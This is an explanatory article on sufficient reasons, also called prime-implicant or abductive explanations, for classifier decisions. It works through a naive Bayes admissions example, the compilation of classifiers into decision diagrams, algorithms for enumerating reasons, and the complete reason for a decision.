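# Sufficient reasons for the decisions of neural networks and random forests

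## What is a sufficient reason for a classifier's decision?

A sufficient reason for a classifier's decision is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application and would reject every application with the same income and debts. If neither the income nor the debts alone would guarantee rejection, the two together are a sufficient reason for it.

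Researchers in explainable AI try to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. The notion of a sufficient reason comes from a group of them who want explanations they can prove. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced it for probabilistic classifiers. Other researchers have since extended it to neural networks and random forests, which are much harder to interpret.

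### Classifiers and their decision functions

A classifier sorts inputs into a finite number of classes, such as "admit" and "reject". Each input, called an instance, has a value for every feature in a fixed list, such as an applicant's exam result and grade average. The class that the classifier assigns to an instance is called the decision.

*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats every classifier as a function that maps instances to classes, called the classifier's decision function. The definition of a sufficient reason refers only to this function, so two classifiers that agree on every instance have the same sufficient reasons for their decisions, even if one is a table of probabilities and the other a neural network.

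A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes stand for uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which of them depend directly on which, together with probabilities that describe each dependence. In a Bayesian-network classifier, one node is the class and others are the features. Given an instance, the classifier computes the probability of the positive class and answers yes if it reaches a chosen threshold. In the simplest version, naive Bayes, the only arrows run from the class to each feature, so it assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class.

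A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. This is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a small example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single unit that applies a ReLU to x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The class is 1 if the result is above zero. The result is zero only when both inputs are 0, so the decision function is "x₁ or x₂". For the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the sufficient reason is x₁ = 1, because the class is then 1 whatever the value of x₂. Real networks have too many inputs and units for sufficient reasons to be found by inspection.

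A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of tests on the features that ends in a class, and each is grown from a different random sample of the training data. In Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), each tree votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins. The widely used Python library scikit-learn instead averages the probabilities that the trees assign to each class, as its *Ensemble methods* page describes. If three trees put the probability of "yes" at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, voting gives "no" by two to one, while averaging gives "yes" with a probability of about 0.62. The same trees can therefore have different decision functions under the two rules, and a sufficient reason under one rule may not be sufficient under the other.

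### A small admissions classifier

Shih and colleagues illustrate their definition with a naive Bayes classifier that decides whether to admit an applicant to a university. It has four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the entrance exam (E), and met the expected grade point average (G).

Each feature has two error rates. The false positive rate is the probability that someone in the "reject" class has the feature, and the false negative rate is the probability that someone in the "admit" class lacks it. The last two columns below are calculated from these rates by division and show how each value of the feature changes the odds of admission.

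| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate | Effect on the odds if present | Effect on the odds if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, work experience | 0.10 | 0.04 | × 9.6 | ÷ 22.5 |
| F, first-time applicant | 0.20 | 0.30 | × 3.5 | ÷ 2.7 |
| E, entrance exam | 0.15 | 0.60 | × 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| G, GPA | 0.11 | 0.03 | × 8.8 | ÷ 29.7 |

Before any features are known, the probability of admission is 0.30. The classifier admits an applicant if the probability given all four features is at least 0.50.

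Take an applicant with work experience who is applying for the first time, but who failed the exam and has a poor GPA. For each class, one multiplies its prior probability by the probabilities of the four observations within that class:

- admit: 0.30 × 0.96 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.003629
- reject: 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.89 = 0.010591

The probability of admission is the first number divided by the sum of both, 0.003629 / 0.014220 = 0.2552. This is below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the applicant. Work experience counted heavily in the applicant's favour, but the poor GPA counted against them even more.

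In this classifier, a "yes" on any feature always raises the probability of admission and a "no" always lowers it, so changing a "no" to a "yes" can never turn an admission into a rejection. Classifiers with this property are called monotone. Most classifiers are not monotone, but here the property lets us find every sufficient reason by hand.

### From implicants to sufficient reasons

The formal definition comes from the logic of yes-or-no variables. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as W for an applicant with work experience and ¬W for one without. A term is a conjunction of literals about different variables, so W¬E describes someone with work experience who failed the exam. A term is an implicant of a formula if the formula is true whenever the term is true, whatever the values of the other variables. It is a prime implicant if dropping any one of its literals would make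 it no longer an implicant. The philosopher W. V. Quine studied prime implicants in the 1950s as a way to simplify logical formulas.

The formula for the admissions classifier is true of exactly the applicants the classifier admits. WFG is an implicant of that formula but not a prime one, because work experience and a good GPA are enough for admission without F, and WG is a prime implicant. To explain a rejection, we use the negated formula, which is true of exactly the applicants the classifier rejects.

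Shih and colleagues define an explanation of this kind by three conditions. Given an instance and its decision, a set of feature values qualifies if

1. all of the values belong to the instance;
2. every instance that contains these values receives the same decision;
3. no smaller part of the set also meets the first two conditions.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives a shorter version of the same definition, in which a sufficient reason is a property of the instance that is also a prime implicant of the formula for the decision.

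The values in a sufficient reason must belong to the instance, which ties the explanation to one applicant. WG is a prime implicant of admission, but it cannot explain why the classifier admitted someone with no work experience. The reason is sufficient because every other instance with the same values gets the same decision. It must also be minimal. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out that without this condition the complete list of features would always qualify, since fixing the entire input fixes the output.

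Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason. One can be found by starting with the whole instance, which guarantees its own decision, and removing values until removing any other would break the guarantee. They also show that two instances with a sufficient reason in common receive the same decision. Two instances with the same decision may not share a sufficient reason, because a classifier can admit two people on entirely different grounds.

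The following table, from Shih and colleagues, gives the probability, the decision and the sufficient reasons for all sixteen possible applicants.

| W | F | E | G | Probability of admission | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 0.0002 | reject | ¬W¬F, ¬W¬E, ¬W¬G, ¬F¬G, ¬E¬G |
| − | − | − | + | 0.0426 | reject | ¬W¬F, ¬W¬E |
| − | − | + | − | 0.0006 | reject | ¬W¬F, ¬W¬G, ¬F¬G |
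| − | − | + | + | 0.1438 | reject | ¬W¬F |
| − | + | − | − | 0.0016 | reject | ¬W¬E, ¬W¬G, ¬E¬G |
| − | + | − | + | 0.2933 | reject | ¬W¬E |
| − | + | + | − | 0.0060 | reject | ¬W¬G |
| − | + | + | + | 0.6105 | admit | FEG |
| + | − | − | − | 0.0354 | reject | ¬F¬G, ¬E¬G |
| + | − | − | + | 0.9057 | admit | WG |
| + | − | + | − | 0.1218 | reject | ¬F¬G |
| + | − | + | + | 0.9732 | admit | WG |
| + | + | − | − | 0.2552 | reject | ¬E¬G |
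| + | + | − | + | 0.9890 | admit | WG |
| + | + | + | − | 0.5642 | admit | WFE |
| + | + | + | + | 0.9971 | admit | WG, WFE, FEG |

The applicant from the hand calculation, with W and F positive and E and G negative, has a single sufficient reason, ¬E¬G. The classifier rejects anyone who fails the exam and has a poor GPA, regardless of their work experience or whether they have applied before.

The applicant in the last row has a positive value for every feature. A subset of these values guarantees admission if the classifier admits every applicant who shares them, whatever their other features. Because the classifier is monotone, we only need to check the least favourable case, in which all the other features are negative. If the classifier admits the applicant in that case, changing any of those features to positive cannot lead to a rejection.

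W and G together are sufficient, because the probability is 0.9057 even when F and E are both negative. None of the other five pairs is sufficient. With W and F, the probability falls to 0.2552 when the exam and the GPA are both negative. The lowest probabilities for the remaining pairs are 0.2933 (F and G), 0.1438 (E and G), 0.1218 (W and E) and 0.0060 (F and E). WG is also minimal, because no single value is sufficient. Even the best of them, a good GPA, can leave the probability as low as 0.0426.

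Of the four sets of three values, WFG and WEG are redundant because they contain WG. The other two are WFE, which gives 0.5642 when the GPA is poor, and FEG, which gives 0.6105 when there is no work experience. Both scores are above the threshold, and both sets are minimal because no pair within them is sufficient. The full set of four values is also redundant because it contains all of these. So the applicant's only sufficient reasons are WG, WFE and FEG.

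A sufficient reason guarantees the decision, but not how confident the classifier is in it. The classifier gives this applicant a probability of 0.9971. If W, F and E stay the same but the GPA changes, the probability falls to 0.5642, which is not far above the threshold but still gives the same decision.

### Minimal does not mean smallest

WG has two values and WFE has three, yet both are minimal because neither contains a superfluous value. Logicians call such sets subset-minimal. A shorter reason may still exist. Descriptions in the literature are sometimes imprecise on this point. In their introduction, Shih and colleagues speak of the "smallest" set of features that makes the others irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only that no part of the set be enough, and they note that reasons for the same decision can differ in length.

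As Marques-Silva observes, we can check whether a sufficient set is subset-minimal by removing each value on its own and seeing whether the guarantee breaks. We don't need to test smaller subsets, because adding values to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If a smaller subset were sufficient, then a subset missing just one value would be too.

The same observation yields a simple way to find a reason. The procedure starts with the whole instance, goes through the features in some order, and discards each one that isn't needed to guarantee the decision. The order matters, as *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) notes. For the applicant with four positive values, the result depends on which feature comes first. Trying to discard W first leaves FEG, which is sufficient and cannot be reduced further. Trying G first leaves WFE. Only trying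 F or E first leads to WG, the shortest reason. All three reasons are correct, and someone who saw just one could easily mistake it for the full explanation.

In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) argue that the smallest reason is worth looking for, because short explanations are easier for people to inspect, communicate and act on. They define a minimum-size explanation as one for which no other explanation of the same decision is shorter. Finding one requires searching among all the possible reasons instead of stopping at the first. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, by contrast, holds that subset-minimal explanations are good enough. The admissions example gives some support to both views. WG is the easiest of the three reasons to grasp. But if the university later found that the applicant's work experience was invented,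 neither WG nor WFE would justify the decision, while the longer FEG would show that the classifier would have admitted the applicant anyway.

### Three names for one notion

Shih and colleagues called these sets PI-explanations, short for prime-implicant explanations. They treated a decision function as a logical formula and applied prime implicants, a standard tool from the theory of such formulas.

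A second group, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), started instead from abduction in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2019. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it, as a doctor does when inferring an illness from symptoms. Here the observation is the classifier's prediction, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the background knowledge is a set of constraints that describes the classifier. An explanation is a set of hypotheses that, together with the background knowledge, logically entails the prediction, hence the name "abductive explanation", which many papers shorten to AXp.

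The analogy is loose in one respect. The doctor does not know whether the patient has the illness, whereas the feature values of an instance are known, and the only question is which of them are needed. But the abductive framing applies broadly. In one example from Ignatiev and colleagues, the inputs are two whole numbers, and the output is 1 unless both are zero or less. For the inputs 3 and 2, there are two minimal explanations, each consisting of one of the numbers. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls the two perspectives equivalent but prefers abduction because it extends naturally to features with many values and to models that output a number instead of a class.

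Darwiche and Hirth adopted the most recent term, "sufficient reason", in 2020 to replace "PI-explanation". They credit Felix Lindner and Katrin Möllney with using it in 2019, in work on moral judgements. They wanted a term that would fit with related ones, since asking what is sufficient for a decision naturally leads to asking what is necessary for it and what all of its sufficient reasons amount to together. Their paper defines terms for these as well.

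Sufficient reasons still go by several names, though for yes-or-no features the names refer to the same sets. Darwiche and Ji (2022) state this correspondence in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, use two of the names for an invented loan applicant, Alice, who has a job but is not male and owns no property. Their classifier accepts only people who have a job and are also either male or property owners. The sufficient reason, or abductive explanation (AXp), for Alice's refusal is "not male and not an owner", and no change to her employment or address would help her. Liu and Lorini prefer AXp because it pairs with "contrastive explanation", the name for a set of features whose change would alter the decision. *MiSS* (July 2026), a paper on classifiers of three-dimensional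 shapes, uses "prime implicants", "AXp" and "sufficient reason" for the same idea in a single sentence.

A sufficient reason differs from feature importance scores, which rate how much each feature contributed to the output. Such scores might rank work experience above the entrance exam, but the applicant with four positive values could not learn from them that work experience and a good GPA were enough to get in.

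## How were sufficient reasons first computed for Bayesian networks?

A table of sixteen applicants was enough to find every sufficient reason for the admissions classifier. But each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the table's size, so a classifier with 30 features would need more than a billion rows. Shih and colleagues avoided the table by rewriting the classifier as a compact logical structure, a step called compilation, and searching that structure for reasons.

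Compilation works because a probabilistic classifier with a threshold is a yes-or-no function, and many different sets of probabilities give the same function. Changing the prior probability of admission from 0.30 to 0.26 or 0.50 would change every applicant's probability but none of the sixteen decisions, so their sufficient reasons would also stay the same.

In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) turned this observation into an algorithm for naive Bayes, fifteen years before anyone used the algorithm to find sufficient reasons. They wanted to test whether two classifiers always agree, and to find how much a probability can change without changing any decision.

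### Naive Bayes as a weighted sum

The first step is to replace probabilities with log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.50, negative below that and positive above it. Multiplying odds then becomes adding log-odds, and the whole classifier becomes a sum:

log-odds of admission = prior log-odds + one weight for each observed feature value

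The weight of an observation is the logarithm of its probability among admitted applicants divided by its probability among rejected ones. For the admissions classifier, natural logarithms give these weights:

| Feature | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|
| W, work experience | +2.26 | −3.11 |
| F, first-time applicant | +1.25 | −0.98 |
| E, entrance exam | +0.98 | −0.35 |
| G, GPA | +2.18 | −3.39 |

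The prior log-odds are −0.85, and the probability threshold of 0.50 becomes zero in log-odds. The applicant who has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has a poor GPA, scores −0.85 + 2.26 + 1.25 − 0.35 − 3.39, or about −1.1. This is below zero, so the classifier rejects the applicant, as it did when we multiplied probabilities.

A linear threshold function compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Single units in some neural networks compute such functions.

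### From the sum to a decision diagram

Chan and Darwiche compile the sum into a decision diagram, a graph with one starting node and two end points, "yes" and "no". Each node except the end points tests one feature and has an outgoing edge for each of that feature's values. Every path tests the features in the same order. To classify an instance, one begins at the starting node and follows the edges that match the instance's values. When all the features are yes-or-no, the diagram is called an ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD. Unlike in a decision tree, separate paths can lead to the same node, which keeps the diagram small.

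Suppose we test the admissions features in the order W, G, F, E. Once we know whether an applicant has work experience, the weight of that answer is a constant, and we can add it to the prior. What remains is a smaller naive Bayes classifier, with three features and a new prior. After we do the same with the GPA, there are four cases, each with its own starting score for the last two features:

- W and G both present: 3.59. Even if F and E are both absent, the total stays above zero, so the classifier always admits.
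- W and G both absent: −7.35. Even if F and E are both present, the total stays below zero, so the classifier always rejects.
- W present, G absent: −1.98.
- W absent, G present: −1.78.

The last two cases correspond to different probabilities of admission, 0.122 and 0.144. In both cases, F and E together add 2.23, which is enough for admission, but neither is enough alone. Both remaining classifiers therefore admit exactly the first-time applicants who passed the exam, so the algorithm can merge them into a single node. The finished diagram has five nodes besides the end points: one for W, two for G, one for F and one for E. A tree with no merging would have fifteen. The number of nodes also depends on the order of the tests, and testing W, F, E and then G gives six.

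The remaining classifiers differ only in their starting scores, so the algorithm can compare those scores instead of comparing decisions instance by instance. Any starting score from −2.23 up to, but not including, −0.90 gives the same decisions on F and E. Chan and Darwiche call such a range an equivalence interval. They compute the intervals from the bottom of the diagram upwards. The interval for "yes" contains every score at or above the threshold, and the interval for "no" contains every score below it. A score is in any other node's interval if, for each answer, adding that answer's weight gives a score in the interval of the child the answer leads to. When a new path's score falls in the interval of an existing node at the same depth, the algorithm connects the path to that node instead of building new nodes.

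### How large the diagram can get

Suppose there are n features with at most b values each. After k features, there are at most bᵏ paths and therefore at most bᵏ nodes. The number of nodes is also limited by how many different classifiers can remain. As the starting score rises, the instances of the remaining features cross the threshold one after another, and the decision function changes only when one of them crosses. The number of different functions is therefore at most the number of remaining instances plus one, or bⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1.

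The first limit is tighter near the top of the diagram, and the second is tighter near the bottom. They meet in the middle, so the total number of nodes is O(b^(n/2)), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of b^(n/2). Building the diagram takes O(n b^(n/2)) time. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion instances but at most 98,317 nodes. Chan and Darwiche generated random classifiers of this size, and the diagrams averaged about 66,000 nodes with a random feature order and about 50,000 with the features sorted by influence.

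Classifiers trained on real data often had diagrams much smaller than the bound. One that classifies mushrooms by 22 features, many with more than two values, has about 10¹⁴ possible instances, but its diagram had only 43,638 nodes. Chan and Darwiche estimated that their method could handle classifiers with up to 50 features in practice.

Shih and colleagues extended the method to latent-tree classifiers. In these, the class is the root of a tree, the features are its leaves, and the nodes in between represent unobserved quantities. Features under the same hidden node can be related even within one class, so their weights can't just be added. The compiler has to branch on all the features in a subtree before it can update the prior to account for them. By always choosing a subtree with at most half of the remaining features, they keep the size to O(b^(3n/4)). In the worst case, there are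 b^(n/2) nodes halfway through, and each has to branch on another n/4 features. For 40 yes-or-no features, b^(n/2) is about a million and b^(3n/4) about a billion, compared with about a trillion instances.

### Why compilation is hard

All these bounds are exponential, and Shih and colleagues do not expect much better ones, because compiling even a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard. A polynomial-time compiler would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems for which none is known.

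Their proof uses one of these problems, number partitioning, which asks whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The proof turns such a list into a naive Bayes classifier with one yes-or-no feature for each number. For the number 3, a "yes" has weight +3 and a "no" has weight −3. The two classes are equally likely before any feature is known, so the score of an instance is the sum of the numbers marked "yes" minus the sum of those marked "no". This score is zero exactly when the instance describes an equal split.

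Flipping every answer in an instance reverses the sign of its score, so if there is no equal split, exactly half of the instances score above zero. If there is one, some instances score zero, and fewer than half score above zero. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 have an equal split because 1 + 2 = 3, so only three of the eight instances have a positive score. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 have no equal split, so four of the eight do.

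Counting the instances that a decision diagram maps to "yes" takes time proportional to the diagram's size, so a fast compiler followed by a count would solve number partitioning quickly.

For some classifiers, the diagram is too large. Chubarian and Turán (2020), in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, cite a lower bound by Takenaga and colleagues, which implies that some naive Bayes classifiers have no exact diagram of polynomial size. Chubarian and Turán therefore build approximate diagrams. Their method works for yes-or-no features and allows each feature to depend directly on one other feature, which naive Bayes does not. The size of the diagram is polynomial in the number of features, the precision of the probabilities and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted probability of disagreement with the original classifier. But a reason computed from such a diagram is guaranteed to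 be sufficient only for the diagram, because the original classifier could decide differently on an instance where the two disagree.

### Finding the reasons in the diagram

A decision diagram makes it easy to check whether a set of values is sufficient. To test whether W and G guarantee admission, one follows only the "present" edge at each W or G node and both edges at every other node. If no path ends in "no", the set is sufficient. The procedure that discards one feature at a time can use this check to find a sufficient reason quickly. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) contrasts this with the case where the function can come in any form, for which finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the decision is the same for every instance, so finding a reason can settle whether a formula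 is always true.

To find all the reasons for a decision, Shih and colleagues adapted a recursive method that Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre developed in the 1990s for listing prime implicants. The method takes one feature at a time and splits the reasons into those that mention the feature and those that don't. For the earlier applicant with four positive values, we can start with W.

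1. A reason that leaves out W has to guarantee admission both with and without work experience. With it, the classifier admits anyone who has a good GPA, or who is a first-time applicant and passed the exam. Without it, the applicant needs F, E and G. Both conditions hold only if F, E and G are all present, so the one reason without W is FEG.
2. A reason that includes W only has to guarantee admission for people with work experience. The minimal sets that do so are G and FE. The algorithm removes any that it has already found in step 1, since those don't need W, and adds W to the rest. This gives WG and WFE.
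3. A prime implicant that contains ¬W cannot be a reason for this applicant, so the algorithm skips that branch altogether.

In a larger classifier, steps 1 and 2 apply the same procedure to the next feature. To explain a rejection, one first swaps the "yes" and "no" ends of the diagram.

Shih and colleagues added the third step. Without it, the algorithm lists the prime implicants of the whole function and only then selects those that fit the instance. On a classifier with 16 features, skipping the irrelevant branches cut the average running time from 0.04 to 0.02 seconds and reduced the diagram that stores the results from 2,144 nodes to 139. Shih and colleagues note that the older algorithms compute covers, which are sets of prime implicants that together are equivalent to the function. Darwiche and Hirth warn that a cover may omit some reasons.

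### Explaining votes in Congress

Shih and colleagues tried their method on a public dataset of 16 key votes by members of the US House of Representatives. They trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict from these votes whether a member was a Republican (the positive class) or a Democrat. The classifier was right for 91.0% of members, and its decision diagram had 630 nodes.

One Republican, whom the classifier identified correctly, had voted yes on seven issues and no on nine. The algorithm returned 30 sufficient reasons for this decision, and the two shortest each fixed nine votes. One of them consisted of yes votes on

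- a freeze on physicians' fees,
- aid to El Salvador,
- the right to sue under the Superfund programme,
- crime,

and no votes on

- the budget resolution,
- a ban on anti-satellite tests,
- aid to the Nicaraguan contras,
- the MX missile,
- duty-free exports.

Any member who voted this way on these nine issues would count as a Republican for the classifier, whatever their other seven votes.

Across all 65,536 possible voting records, the algorithm found 506 different reasons:

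| Votes fixed by the reason | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

So a few hundred reasons account for tens of thousands of possible decisions. But even the shortest reason lists more than half of a member's votes, and there are 30 such lists for why the classifier labeled this congressman a Republican. A sufficient reason also explains only the classifier's decision, which is wrong for 9% of members.

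### Minimum-cardinality explanations

The same paper proposes a second kind of explanation, the minimum-cardinality explanation, which can be much shorter. It shows which of an instance's positive features are responsible for a positive decision. To find one, we change as many positive features to negative as we can while keeping the decision positive, and leave the negative features unchanged. For a negative decision, we swap the roles of positive and negative features.

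The only such explanation for the applicant with four positive values is an applicant who has work experience and a good GPA but has applied before and failed the exam. The classifier still admits this applicant with only two positive features. The explanation matches the sufficient reason WG. The other two sufficient reasons, WFE and FEG, have no matching explanation because they are longer.

Shih and colleagues prove that for monotone classifiers like this one, the minimum-cardinality explanations match the shortest sufficient reasons. If such a classifier admits someone with only W and G, it will admit everyone who has both. Minimum-cardinality explanations take linear time to compute from a decision diagram, so computing one is a fast way to find a shortest sufficient reason for a monotone classifier.

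The congressman's nine-vote reason shows that the votes classifier is not monotone. In a monotone classifier, a sufficient reason for a positive decision never needs a negative value, but his contains five no votes. His decision also has five minimum-cardinality explanations, each with three yes votes. One consists of the physicians' fees, El Salvador and crime votes, so he would still be classified as a Republican if he had voted no on all thirteen other issues. This explanation is easier to take in than the nine-vote reason, but it does not guarantee the same decision for members who share those three yes votes and also voted yes on some of the other issues. The nine-vote reason guarantees the decision for every member who shares those nine votes, however they voted on the other seven issues.

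This explanation was also the most common one among the 32,256 voting records that the classifier labels Republican. Shih and colleagues found that its three issues were the ones on which the fewest Republicans in the data had voted no.

### A shortcut for naive Bayes

Compilation represents every decision the classifier could make, which is a lot of work to explain just one. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that for naive Bayes one can skip compilation and work directly with the weighted sum.

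For the applicant with four positive values, we calculate how much the score would fall if each feature alone took its worst value. The losses are 5.57 for G, 5.38 for W, 2.23 for F and 1.33 for E. If all four features took their worst values, the score would be −8.68. Fixing a feature at its actual value recovers its loss, so a set of features is sufficient if their losses add up to at least 8.68. To find the smallest such set, we take the largest losses first. G alone is not enough, but G and W together recover 10.94, so the smallest sufficient set is WG.

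The largest-first rule always gives a shortest reason because each feature adds exactly one value to the explanation. If features could add different amounts to its length, choosing them to reach the required total loss would be a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Most of the running time goes to sorting the losses, which takes time proportional to n log n for n features.

The method can also list further reasons. It goes through the sorted features, including or excluding each one, and continues down a branch only if the features still available can make up the shortfall. Every branch it explores therefore leads to another reason, and the time between reasons also grows no faster than n log n. In tests on 37 datasets, the average instance had more than 29,000 reasons, even though the program stopped at a million. It never needed more than 12 seconds for an instance.

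Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with the compilation software from Shih, Choi and Darwiche. The compilation software could compile only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. Even on those nine, it took 4 to 20 times as long to list the reasons, not counting compilation time. The test somewhat disadvantaged compilation, because the software accepted only yes-or-no features and the researchers had to split each feature with more values into several. But the gap is large, and for naive Bayes the direct method is clearly the better way to get reasons.

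The shortcut requires each feature to add a separate amount to the score, so it doesn't work when features depend on one another. One can also use a decision diagram to find whether two classifiers ever give different decisions for the same instance, how many instances get a positive decision, or whether the classifier is monotone, which a list of reasons for one instance doesn't show.

### General networks and more than two classes

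*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended compilation to Bayesian networks of any structure. In such a network, an observation can change what the remaining features indicate about the class, as well as the probability of the class. The compiler therefore arranges the features in blocks, with a hidden variable between one block and the next through which all the influence passes. It can then recognise when different observations leave equivalent classifiers, and merge those classifiers as before.

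*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, March 2026) presented a faster compiler that also handles more than two classes. For each class, the compiler produces a logical formula as a tractable circuit, meaning one whose structure lets certain questions be answered quickly. In the paper's example, a network assigns patients to one of three types of a disease. It assigns type 2 to a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. High blood pressure with the positive scan is one sufficient reason for this decision, and high blood pressure with the normal heart rate is the other.

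Much of the new compiler's work is checking whether the features observed so far already determine the decision. Suppose it is checking whether type 2 can still turn out more probable than type 1. The features not yet observed depend on the earlier ones only through a small group of hidden variables. For each possible state of these variables, the compiler calculates the joint probability of type 2, the observations and that state, and subtracts the same quantity for type 1. The final comparison is a sum of these differences, each multiplied by a probability, so if no difference is positive, type 2 cannot turn out more probable than type 1, whatever the remaining features are. If type 2 has a higher joint probability than every other type in every state, it is certain to be the most probable. In both cases the compiler stops without branching on the remaining features.

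Zhang and Darwiche tested the two compilers on 554 problems from five networks, with a four-hour limit per problem. All had two classes, because the 2019 compiler could not handle more. The 2019 compiler finished 166 problems and the new one 492. The table gives the times for four problems that Shih, Choi and Darwiche had used in 2019. They come from a network with 223 variables, 22 of them features, and differ in which variable is the class.

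| Class variable | 2019 compiler (seconds) | 2026 compiler (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 | 12 |
| CNBG | 24,374 | 30 |
| MDA | 26,614 | 1,936 |
| VKE | 27,495 | 262 |

The speed-up ranges from about 14 times to almost 1,000 times, depending on the problem. Both methods produce compact circuits. For CNBG, the new compiler's circuit has 2,453 nodes and covers more than four million instances. However, no benchmark problem had more than 30 features, and the new compiler still left 62 unfinished.

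## What follows once every sufficient reason for a decision is known?

Answering some questions about a decision requires all of its sufficient reasons. One reason can show that the decision was guaranteed, but not whether the exam result was essential or whether the decision depended on the applicant's gender. Even one missing reason can lead to a wrong answer, which is why Darwiche and Hirth criticise the 2018 listing method for relying on covers.

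An example is the function (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If Z is true, the decision depends on X, and if Z is false, it depends on Y. The function's three prime implicants are X ∧ Z, Y ∧ ¬Z and X ∧ Y. The last is an implicant because Z makes no difference when X and Y are both true. But the first two already cover every positive instance, so an algorithm that only looks for a cover can leave out X ∧ Y.

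When X, Y and Z are all true, the sufficient reasons for the decision are XY and XZ. Someone who saw only XZ would think Z was essential, but the decision stays the same if Z becomes false, because XY still holds. The recursive method of Shih and colleagues avoids this error only if it searches exhaustively for the reasons that leave a feature out.

### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. In the example, this is XZ ∨ XY, which simplifies to X ∧ (Y ∨ Z).

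Darwiche equivalently defines the complete reason as the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and can be built from the instance's own values using only "and" and "or". Without the restriction to the instance's own values, the weakest condition would be the formula for the whole class, which is the same for every positive instance and so would not explain any one of them.

The complete reason contains the same information as the full list, because its prime implicants are exactly the sufficient reasons. Combining two terms can produce a new prime implicant only if a variable is positive in one and negative in the other, as when XZ and Y¬Z give XY. Sufficient reasons for the same decision never conflict in this way, because all their values come from the same instance.

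For the university applicant with four positive values, the complete reason is WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG. It holds when at least two of the following are true: the applicant has work experience, has a good GPA, or is a first-time applicant who passed the exam. This description is easier to understand than the three separate reasons.

The complete reason also separates instances that get the same decision for different reasons. Darwiche and Ji call two instances congruent if the values they share guarantee the decision, and they prove that an instance satisfies the complete reason exactly when it is congruent to the original. In the example, the instance with X false, Y true and Z false also gets a yes. But it shares only Y with the original, and Y alone does not guarantee a yes, so the instance does not satisfy X ∧ (Y ∨ Z).

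### Computing the complete reason in two steps

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all may be impractical. Darwiche and Hirth showed how to compute the complete reason without listing them, if the decision function is available as a suitable tractable circuit. In such a circuit, every "or" tests one variable and has the form (Z ∧ α) ∨ (¬Z ∧ β), where α is what must hold if Z is true and β is what must hold if Z is false. The inputs to an "and" share no variables. Replacing each node of a decision diagram with an "or" of this form produces such a circuit in linear time.

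The algorithm has two steps:

1. **Add the consensus term.** To each "or", add α ∧ β as a third option. The example becomes (Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Y). This doesn't change the function, because if α and β both hold, one of the original options is true whatever the value of Z.
2. **Delete the literals that contradict the instance.** Replace each of them with "false". Here Z is true, so ¬Z becomes false and the middle option disappears. What remains is (Z ∧ X) ∨ (X ∧ Y), which is X ∧ (Y ∨ Z).

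Without the first step, the second would leave only Z ∧ X, and the reason XY would be lost again.

Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many sufficient reasons there are. Listing the reasons can still take exponential time, but many questions can be answered without a list. In the resulting circuit, each variable appears only in the form it has in the instance, which makes it easy to check whether the circuit can be true. For example, a value belongs to every sufficient reason if the circuit can't be true when that value is set to false.

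Explaining a negative decision requires a circuit for the negated function. Decision diagrams are easy to negate, but other circuits of this kind can be hard to negate. *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*, the journal version of Darwiche and Hirth's paper (2022), therefore assumes that circuits for both the function and its negation are available.

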